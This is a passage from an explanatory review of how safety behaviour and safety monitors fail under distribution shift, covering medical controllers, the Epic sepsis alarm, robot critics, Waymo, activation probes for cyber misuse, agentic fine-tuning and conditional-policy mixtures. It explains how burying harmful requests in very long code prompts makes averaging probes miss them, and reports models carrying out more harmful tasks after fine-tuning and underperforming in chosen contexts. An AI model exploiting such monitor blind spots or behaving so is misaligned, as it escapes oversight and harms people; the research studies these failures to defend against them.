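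The general theorem is weaker, because its coefficient can fall below 1. In one of Slutzky and colleagues' numerical tests, ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and κ = 0.9, so the coefficient is 0.243 / ‖A‖. It is 4.9 for ‖A‖ = 0.05 but only 0.81 for ‖A‖ = 0.3, where the theorem no longer rules out a smaller constant for the safe controller. But the ratios they estimated were consistently above 1, even for random systems that violated the assumptions, so the coefficient probably understates the real difference.

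### Imitating safe and unsafe teachers

In the experiments, a student neural network learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher on some tasks and was then tested on new ones. For linear control with ten-dimensional states, one version learned the function from Q to K directly from 64,000 training tasks, and another learned from sampled actions on 800 tasks.

The quadcopter students learned to fly to 30 target positions and were then tested on ten others. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another handled worst-case gusts with a force of up to 20% of the quadcopter's weight. In the last experiment, a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, learned to create and update customer records by imitating GPT-5.2. It trained on 24 types of task and was tested on six others. The safe teacher followed rules such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering an invalid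 phone number.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Linear control, learned directly | Safe | 1.21 | 1,265.53 |
| | Unsafe | 13.21 | 14.16 |
| Linear control, learned from actions | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (forbidden cubes) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Safe (gusts) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
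| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

For customer records, the error is the percentage of actions that do not exactly match the teacher's. In the other rows, it is the squared difference from the teacher's output, divided by the squared size of that output and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 1,265.53 therefore means a typical deviation of about 36% of the size of the teacher's output, and 14.16 means about 4%.

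When the students learned the linear controllers directly, the safe teacher's student fitted its training tasks more closely than the other student did, but its error on new tasks was 89 times as high. In 20 dimensions its error was 31 times as high, a smaller gap mainly because the unsafe controller had become harder to learn. The language-model students had almost the same error on familiar types of task, but the safe teacher's student did nine percentage points worse on new types.

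Small differences per action can also build up over a task. The safe teacher took about 9.9 actions per run and the unsafe teacher about 8.7. If errors were independent, the safe teacher's student would match its teacher throughout a new task in about 5% of runs, and the unsafe teacher's student would do so in about 20%.

### How well the explanation holds up

The experiments support the claim that safe behaviour is harder to carry over to new tasks, but they are only loosely connected to the theorem. The linear systems in the table had ‖A‖ = 0.5 and random matrices, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also does not directly address errors on new tasks, so Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier work linking a high Lipschitz constant to difficulty in generalising.

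That connection can mislead because the constant measures only the steepest change, however few tasks it affects. The theorem's coefficient is largest when ‖A‖ is close to zero. In one dimension with a = 0.01, b = 0.5 and r = 1, the safe controller is about 100 times as sensitive as the unsafe one, but only while q is below about 0.04. Above that, the safe controller stops changing, and over the whole range it changes by just 0.02. The ratio is high mostly because the unsafe controller hardly reacts to the task, and a student could easily learn either controller.

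A more serious limitation is that imitation error doesn't measure how often the student breaks a safety rule. A quadcopter can deviate a lot from its teacher in open air without harm, but a tiny deviation beside a forbidden cube may cause a violation. In the customer-records experiment, a student that gives the right warning in different words is marked wrong. The safe teacher took 324 more actions than the unsafe one, about 12% of its total. If its student got all of these wrong on new tasks and otherwise did as well as the unsafe teacher's student, its error would be about 27%, close to the measured 25.94%. Failures on the extra actions alone could therefore explain the gap between the students. These failures could be missing warnings, which would be a real safety problem, or just reworded ones. The benchmark can check automatically whether an agent followed the rules, but the published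 comparison uses only exact matches.

The experiments also compare two different students, so they do not show a single agent keeping its skill while losing its safety. Other work has shown this, including Kwon and colleagues' tests on simulated diabetes patients. The higher error of the safe teacher's student could come from its safety behaviour or its task skill. Slutzky and colleagues chose imitation error because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable, which would make rewards hard to compare. Measuring violations and task success separately for each student would have tested more directly whether safety transfers worse than skill.

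Some of the difficulty may come from what the students could not observe. The quadcopter student received its own state and the target position but no map of the cubes, so it could learn where a cube was only from flights that steered round it. The flights to its 30 training targets may not have shown how to avoid a cube on the way to a new target. The language-model student did not receive the safety rules either. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution. For the quadcopter, the distance to the nearest cube in each direction would be an obvious candidate, as it was for the maze prior.

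They also doubt that more training on a limited set of tasks will be enough. More variety may help, though. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. But moving the coin slightly usually requires only a small change of route. If a small change in the task can switch the safe route from one side of a partition to the other, the training tasks would have to be much closer together near the point where the route switches.

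## Measured failures in medicine and robotics

Slutzky and colleagues compared students by how closely they copied a teacher, not by how often they broke a safety limit. Kwon and colleagues measured safety-limit violations directly in their diabetes treatment simulator.

### Diabetes treatment on new patients

Kwon and colleagues used eight standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning to train policies that recommend meals and insulin doses for simulated patients. A sensor read each patient's blood sugar every five minutes. They trained each policy on a single patient (a child, an adolescent or an adult) with one of three forms of diabetes (type 1, type 2 with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one). They then tested it, with no further training, on nine other patients of the same age group and diabetes type. The patients differed in body weight, in how fast they absorbed food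 and in their sensitivity to insulin, which was hidden. The policy received blood sugar readings and records of recent meals and doses.

Two clinical measures define safety here. Time in range is the share of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and it should be above 80%. The risk index is the average of a score that is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises towards both extremes, and it should stay below 5. A reading of 70 or 180 scores about 7.7, and a severely low reading of 54 scores about 18. During training, the algorithms limited a related cost signal, not these two measures.

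| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
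| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patients but broke both on new patients. Time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, so a new patient spent two to three more hours a day outside that range. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, never learned to control blood sugar, so its result can't be used to measure transfer.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. Kwon and colleagues also list results for each type of diabetes, and averaging those gives losses of about 5 to 12 points. By that calculation, all seven algorithms still break both limits, though CPO only just misses 80%. Low blood sugar is the more acute danger, and it was more frequent than high blood sugar for all seven in every type of diabetes, even though the simulator blocks insulin when the reading is below 70 and lets a patient eat at once.

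Episode length alone should not explain the gap between the training patients and the new patients. Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes lasted seven, so errors may have had more time to build up in testing, but Kwon and colleagues report using seven-day episodes for the training patients' results as well. Length could still contribute if a policy that is slightly wrong for a patient drifts further off each day. A one-day test on the new patients would show whether it does.

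The more important qualification is that each policy was trained on only one patient. Kwon and colleagues chose this because data from real patients are scarce, but it makes the training data as narrow as possible. Kenton and colleagues' agents walked into lava after training on too few layouts, and too little variety in training may also explain some of the gap here. Training each policy on several patients might reduce that gap.

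The failure in this study was visible in the data that the policy uses. The sensor is noisy and drifts a little, but it records blood sugar throughout, including the hours out of range, so a clinic that checked its patients' readings would see the problem. Reward would probably have revealed it too, since policies with higher reward also had more time in range. The researchers found the failure by testing for it.

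### A shield that forecasts blood sugar

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that checks the policy's recommendations without changing the policy itself. It pairs each of the policy's top-rated insulin doses with every available meal size and forecasts blood sugar for up to two hours. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, or rises above a threshold somewhat under 180, the shield makes that combination less likely. If blood sugar is already below 60, it skips the forecast, blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

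The forecaster is a neural network that produces several possible blood sugar trajectories. For a new patient, it finds the weighted mix of trajectories that best fits recent readings, then uses that mix to predict later ones. It doesn't need retraining because the weights can be calculated directly by least squares.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of ε = 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true value by more than ε at any point in the period. Kwon and colleagues prove that any action the shield permits then satisfies

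P(blood sugar stays at or above 70) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is by subtraction. If the forecast stays at 80 or more and is at most 10 too high, the true blood sugar stays at 70 or more. The same argument with the signs reversed covers high blood sugar.

The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the forecaster is for the new patient. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at roughly twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL on held-out days of simulated data. On unseen patients, the average error ranged from about 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes to about 30 for children with type 1, apparently in the same units. If forecasts for these children are wrong by 30 on average, many must be wrong by more than 10, and the assumption fails for low blood sugar, high blood sugar or both. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%. In effect, the margin is a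 second safety prior, because it came from familiar data and nothing adjusts it when the patient changes.

The assumption also has to hold in each situation, not just on average. If 5% of all forecasts are far too high, those may be the cases in which the shield allows a dangerous dose. And the theorem covers only one decision at a time, while a patient's day involves 288 decisions.

The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested is also weaker than the one in the theorem, because it makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from an action's score before a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the policy would choose a risky action 99% of the time and the shield does not penalize the alternatives, subtracting 5 lowers that probability to about 40%, and subtracting 10 lowers it to less than 0.5%. The shield also suspends its forecasts when blood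 sugar is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it overreact. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover patients already close to the lower limit.

Even so, the shield helped most policies on new patients. With every algorithm except PCPO, it added 3.5 to 14.2 points of time in range for type 2 patients with a pump and 0.7 to 11.8 for those without one. For type 1 patients, it added 3.1 to 8.1 points with six of the algorithms and made almost no difference with CUP. Of the 21 combinations of seven algorithms and three types of diabetes, 2 met both limits on new patients without the shield and 14 met them with it.

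In some cases the shield also made blood sugar less steady. Large swings are harmful in themselves, and doctors measure them by the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Among type 2 patients without a pump, the shield raised this figure by 4.4 to 5.5 points for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute the increase to rescue meals, which end a dangerous low by raising blood sugar quickly. In all three cases low readings became less frequent but high ones more so. With TRPO-Lag, lows fell from 20.8% to 14.0% and highs rose from 0.7% to 3.6%.

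This problem was much worse with a simpler, fixed-rule shield modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. For type 1 patients treated by PPO-Lag, the shield cut lows from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised highs from 2.0% to 14.2%, and the risk index worsened from 5.5 to 9.4.

These results assume that patients follow every recommendation. When simulated patients accepted only half, the forecasting shield's average gain for CRPO fell from 9.2 points to 2.9. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and both are common outside a simulator.

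### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, released an alarm that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of other hospitals then adopted it. A false negative is a patient with sepsis whom the alarm does not flag in time.

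The usual measure of such an alarm is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test that Michigan Medicine researchers published in 2021, which found an AUROC of 0.63 across about 38,000 hospitalisations. The alarm went off in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. After an alarm, the patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis later in the stay.

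Much of the drop from Epic's figures may come from differences in how sepsis was measured rather than from distribution shift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

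Better evidence of a shift comes from comparing hospitals under a single definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at four US health systems and found that the original alarm's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An earlier comparison, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the alarm did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with multiple conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an overall AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

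A hospital's routine checks could easily have made the alarm look better than it was by counting every alarm before the official onset of sepsis as a success, even when doctors were already treating the patient. The original version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that the alarm could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

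This case comes closer to silent failure than the diabetes study does. The hospitals could have identified the missed patients from their own records, but only if someone compared those records with the alarms, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally. The frequent alarms may even have made the system seem thorough. But the evaluations measured the alarm's accuracy, not what each hospital was monitoring, so they do not prove that any hospital saw normal figures while its miss rate rose.

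Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had tuned the new version, and its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It beat the original at every site.

The scores were still not comparable across hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory Healthcare needed an alarm threshold of 37 and the University of Michigan needed 14. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had fewer alarms and caught fewer than 60% of cases, and staff would probably have noticed only the drop in alarms. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the developer considers scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made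 up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold of 14 would have caught about 42% of all cases in time.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. Staff could not see the scores, so the alarm did not influence treatment. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range at hospitals that had tuned the model. When they checked each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62. Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff repeated alerts, reduced it to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that, with muting, early false alarms suppress later alarms that matter.

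Their results by age show how a hospital with younger patients could miss a larger share of its sepsis cases even if its AUROC stayed the same or improved. Among patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87, but the alarm caught only 35% of sepsis cases at the threshold Epic recommended for initial testing. Among patients over 69, the AUROC was 0.75, but the alarm caught 67% at that threshold. The figure for younger patients is imprecise because it is based on only 54 cases.

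### Robot safety critics in changed scenes

Shithil and Liu trained safety critics on recorded robot runs and tested them on new runs, both in the original scene and in a changed one. In simulation, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, or carry a nut to a peg without dropping or jamming it. For these tasks, they changed the scene's appearance and the task set-up. In the USB task described earlier, with its added objects and rearranged cables, the real arm also had to avoid pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a motherboard.

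The table gives percentages for three of the critics, first in the original scene and then in the changed one.

| Task | Critic | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Blocks | Single estimate | 23 → 39 | 7 → 29 |
| | Ensemble | 14 → 37 | 5 → 15 |
| | SEVI | 8 → 27 | 6 → 12 |
| Nut | Single estimate | 77 → 62 | 19 → 41 |
| | Ensemble | 61 → 66 | 11 → 15 |
| | SEVI | 34 → 52 | 17 → 17 |
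| USB | Single estimate | 42 → 49 | 19 → 35 |
| | Ensemble | 18 → 57 | 25 → 15 |
| | SEVI | 18 → 43 | 14 → 9 |

Shithil and Liu's critic, SEVI, missed the fewest unsafe runs of the three critics in every condition, but its miss rate rose by 18 to 25 percentage points when the scene changed. The single-estimate critic's apparent improvement on the nut task came only from flagging more runs of every kind. In the changed scene, it flagged 38% of unsafe runs and 41% of safe ones, which is no better than chance.

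If half of all runs are unsafe, SEVI's alarm counts fall on all three tasks, so they would have been misleading in the same way as the ensemble's counts on the USB task. On the block task, an operator who investigated each alarm could have noticed that false alarms had doubled. On the other two tasks, the share of safe runs that SEVI flagged stayed the same or fell.

SEVI's uncertainty estimate ought to help in an unfamiliar scene. On the changed USB task, a version that used only predicted risk caught 54% of unsafe runs, and the full version caught 57%. The full version's main advantage was that it flagged only 9% of safe runs, compared with 36% for the risk-only version. But the full version raises an alarm if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, so with the same critic and risk threshold it could not flag fewer runs. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way,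 and the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the uncertainty estimate.

As in the diabetes study, the researchers were looking for these failures. They could detect them because they knew how each run had ended, either from the simulator's internal state or, on the real arm, from force limits and human annotation. The tests in changed scenes scored only predictions. Shithil and Liu counted accidents separately, while the robot was learning. On the USB task, SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour session, compared with 35 for a single-estimate critic using the same recovery policy. How many accidents the extra misses would cause in a changed scene remains unknown.

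### School buses and driverless cars

The cause of a safety component's failure is harder to establish outside the laboratory. Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo issued a recall and said it had updated the software in all affected cars by November 2025. But Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents known to the US road safety regulator happened after that date. In November 2026, the regulator opened a review of whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

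People outside Waymo revealed many of these incidents. The first investigation followed a video from Atlanta, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Collision statistics alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026.

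This is a documented failure of a safety function in the field, but nobody has shown that it failed because it did not transfer to new conditions. The update may have worked in the situations Waymo's engineers tested and failed on streets or buses that looked different, or it may have been faulty everywhere. We cannot tell which from the incident counts. They are not rates, and they could have risen because the cars drove more miles or more people were watching for violations.

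## Measured failures in language models

Researchers can test transfer more cleanly in language models than in cars on public roads, because they can give the same model inputs that differ mainly in one respect, such as length.

### Probes on longer inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe reuses activations the model already computes, so it costs over 10,000 times less than having a second language model read each prompt. The single-message attacks in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the test, the researchers surrounded other harmful requests with large amounts of code. They built long harmless prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

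A request for an attack remains one when code surrounds it, so the rule for labeling prompts correctly is the same at any length. But the training data contained no prompts this long, so they fall outside the support of the source distribution.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Ordinary short prompts flagged (%) | Ordinary long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
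| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 8.35 | 0.0 | 1.88 | 43.97 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The linear probe fails because it averages a score over all tokens. Suppose the 200 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 1.2, so the probe flags it. If the same request is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1 and the probe misses it.

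The attention probe learns to give more weight to relevant tokens, but the weights must add up to 1, so a very large number of slightly relevant tokens can outweigh a few important ones. Kramár and colleagues write that this causes too many alarms on long inputs. But in their results, the probe flagged no ordinary long prompts and missed most of the attacks at the threshold they used.

An operator would have had little reason to suspect either probe, because both flagged a smaller share of ordinary prompts when the prompts were long, so users would have had less to complain about. The study's overall error score also understates the problem, because it counts wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt ten times as much as missing an attack. The attention probe missed 29 times as many long attacks as the rolling-window probe, but its overall error was 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-window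 probe.

This is a silent failure in which a signal existed but nobody monitored it. An attention probe that had also trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, so the activations contained the necessary information. Even a general test for distribution shift would have detected the change in length.

### What the remedies cost

Training the probe on long prompts worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training chips' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out.

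Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One probe, which used only the highest-scoring token in each prompt, missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score highly by accident. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would cause one about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

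The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of a single odd token and prevents distant code from diluting a harmful request. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found another probe, also trained without long prompts, that missed 4.76% of long attacks.

The researchers also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. A cascade alone does not solve the length problem. If the surrounding code pulls the probe's score far below the threshold, the probe classifies the prompt as clearly harmless and does not pass it to the language model.

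Besides length, another difficult shift was to attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these attacks, even though its training data included such conversations.

### Probes on simulated and real tools

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report a shift that barely reduced their probe's performance. The probe monitors Beam, a language model made by Reflection AI, as it runs commands and reads the results as an agent. Building real environments for training is expensive, so in many of the training conversations another language model simulated the tools' responses. The researchers tested whether a probe trained on these simulated responses would work when the tools really ran.

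Each probe's score is the share of harmful passages it catches, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10% and rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On conversations with real tools, a probe trained on real tools scored 0.903 and one trained on simulated tools scored 0.892. The difference before rounding was −0.012 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.001), which corresponds to a drop from about 82% to 79% in the average share of harmful passages caught.

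The kind of shift partly explains the contrast with Gemini. Running the tools for real changes the text they return, but the requests came from the same automated campaign and were labelled by the same procedure. The probe was therefore unlikely to depend on whether a tool's response was authentic, whereas the averaging probe on Gemini depended directly on the number of tokens. Alfano and colleagues' probe also updates a running state at each token instead of averaging, and its training conversations were already long, with a median of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000.

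In the same study, changing the source of the conversations hurt a probe trained only on the automated campaign far more than moving from simulated to real tools did, even though the move to real tools sounds like the bigger change. The probe scored 0.937 on new conversations from that campaign but 0.698 on conversations from actual deployment and outside vendors, and the average share of harmful passages it caught fell from about 88% to 43%. Training on a mixture of all the sources, with slightly fewer labelled passages in total, raised the second score to 0.836 and lowered the first by only 0.007. The remaining gap is probably partly because the deployment conversations are harder to classify.

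The two studies also measure different things. Kramár and colleagues fixed each probe's threshold on validation data and counted the attacks it missed in the new setting. Alfano and colleagues used a metric that depends only on how the probe ranks harmful passages relative to harmless ones. If all of a probe's scores were lower by the same amount when the tools were real, the ranking would not change, but a probe with a fixed threshold would miss more harmful passages.

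In their other tests, the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold varied with the source of the data. They set the final probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. In the test data, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from the campaign, 6.9% from deployment and about 19% from one vendor, though the last figure is imprecise. It flagged 0.56% of a separate collection of harmless coding sessions. The −0.012 result is therefore good evidence that the probe can still separate harmful passages from harmless ones when the tools are real, but weaker evidence that its miss rate would stay the same.

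### Fine-tuning for agent tasks

Further training on harmless work can weaken a model's disposition to refuse harmful requests, which has no separate threshold that engineers can adjust. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on demonstrations of ordinary web browsing or coding, then gave each model both ordinary and harmful tasks to carry out with tools. This experiment compares each model before and after training, unlike the customer-records experiment, which compared two different students.

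The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 32.9 → 64.4 | 26.0 → 6.9 |
| | Code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 20.6 → 54.8 | 4.1 → 4.1 |
| | Code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
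| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 49.3 → 60.3 | 2.7 → 11.0 |
| | Code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but this does not always mean that it had become less likely to refuse. A model that can barely use a website will also fail at harmful tasks on it. GLM's refusal rate on web tasks did not change, so the rise in its harmful task completion from 21% to 55% came from tasks it had previously failed or otherwise left undone. Qwen refused more harmful web tasks than before but still completed more of them.

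Llama's result on code is the clearest evidence of lost safety. The model's success on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8%, while its refusals fell from 15% to 3% and the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose by 23 percentage points. Refusals also fell sharply for Gemini-2.0-flash, but only slightly for GPT-4o-mini. In most of these cases, a developer who measured only success on ordinary tasks would have seen an improvement.

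Even before fine-tuning, no model refused more than about 40% of the harmful tasks, and most refused fewer than 20%. This suggests that refusal learned in chat transfers poorly to tool use. But Hahm and colleagues did not test the same requests in ordinary chat, so their results do not show how much lower refusal rates are in tool use than in chat.

### Training on stories about well-behaved AI

Developers might hope that a disposition will be more robust if a model learns it earlier in training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests this by adding a training stage after the initial training on general text and before the training in reasoning. The model was about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models.

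One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems face a choice and behave well. A second copy was trained on the same number of documents in which the AI systems behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that could mask the differences between them.

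On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the "good" copy ranked first, the untreated copy second and the "bad" copy last, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the earlier work by Tice and colleagues that supplied the documents, where aligned models chose the better answer about 75% of the time and misaligned ones about 60%. The differences were smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less like the training documents.

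In chat, the effect of the stories' content mostly disappeared. The "good" and "bad" copies scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The "good" copy did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone, and the "bad" copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term interests. Both scored at least as well as the untreated copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may matter more than whether the characters behave well. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

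A team that had used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the method worked. The result is still narrow, because it covers one set of documents and one model size. The extra training might also have made the models better at recognising tests, which the experiment did not control for.

### Which policy training selects

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, presented at ICLR in 2026, proposes an explanation for why a disposition might change in one context and not in another. A model may contain several conditional policies, each of which behaves differently in different contexts, and training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. If so, good results in training show that the selected policy behaves well there but do not show how it behaves in other contexts.

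Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe this as a weighted mixture. For a prompt x and a response y,

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x)

Each πᵢ is a fixed policy, and wᵢ is the probability that the model uses it. The weights come from a softmax over adjustable numbers ηᵢ. Reinforcement learning then changes each ηᵢ at the rate

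wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training prompts and R is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose two policies start with a weight of 0.5 each, and one earns 0.6 on the training prompts while the other earns 0. The mixture earns 0.3, so η rises at a rate of 0.15 for the better policy and falls at the same rate for the other. With enough training, the weight of the worse policy approaches zero. What either policy does on other prompts never enters the calculation.

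Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead. If both have reward r, the gap between their η values changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂) · (r − R), which is positive as long as policy 1 is ahead and some worse policy remains in the mixture. Suppose two policies answer chat questions equally well, but only one refuses harmful requests when it has tools. Training on chat would then favour whichever started with more weight, even if it was the unsafe one.

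To demonstrate the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on 1,500 examples to act as a mixture of two policies, Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on prompts with label A, rewarding only correct answers.

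The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. The original model had scored 65%, so the training had mostly restored an existing ability under label A while suppressing it under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and in a version where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

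Another experiment used the years 2024 to 2027 as contexts. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 fixed its performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2027. A developer who kept retraining on the latest data would see good results each time, but the model would still underperform on later tasks.

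The researchers deliberately put these policies into the models and warn that natural failures may look different. Their experiments show that this kind of failure is possible, not that it is common. Hahm and colleagues offer some evidence from models that nobody had built as mixtures. Their fine-tuned Llama model refused none of the harmful web tasks by default, but it refused all of them when they forced it to begin each response with "I can't". The model must still have been able to refuse, so fine-tuning had mainly changed how its responses began.

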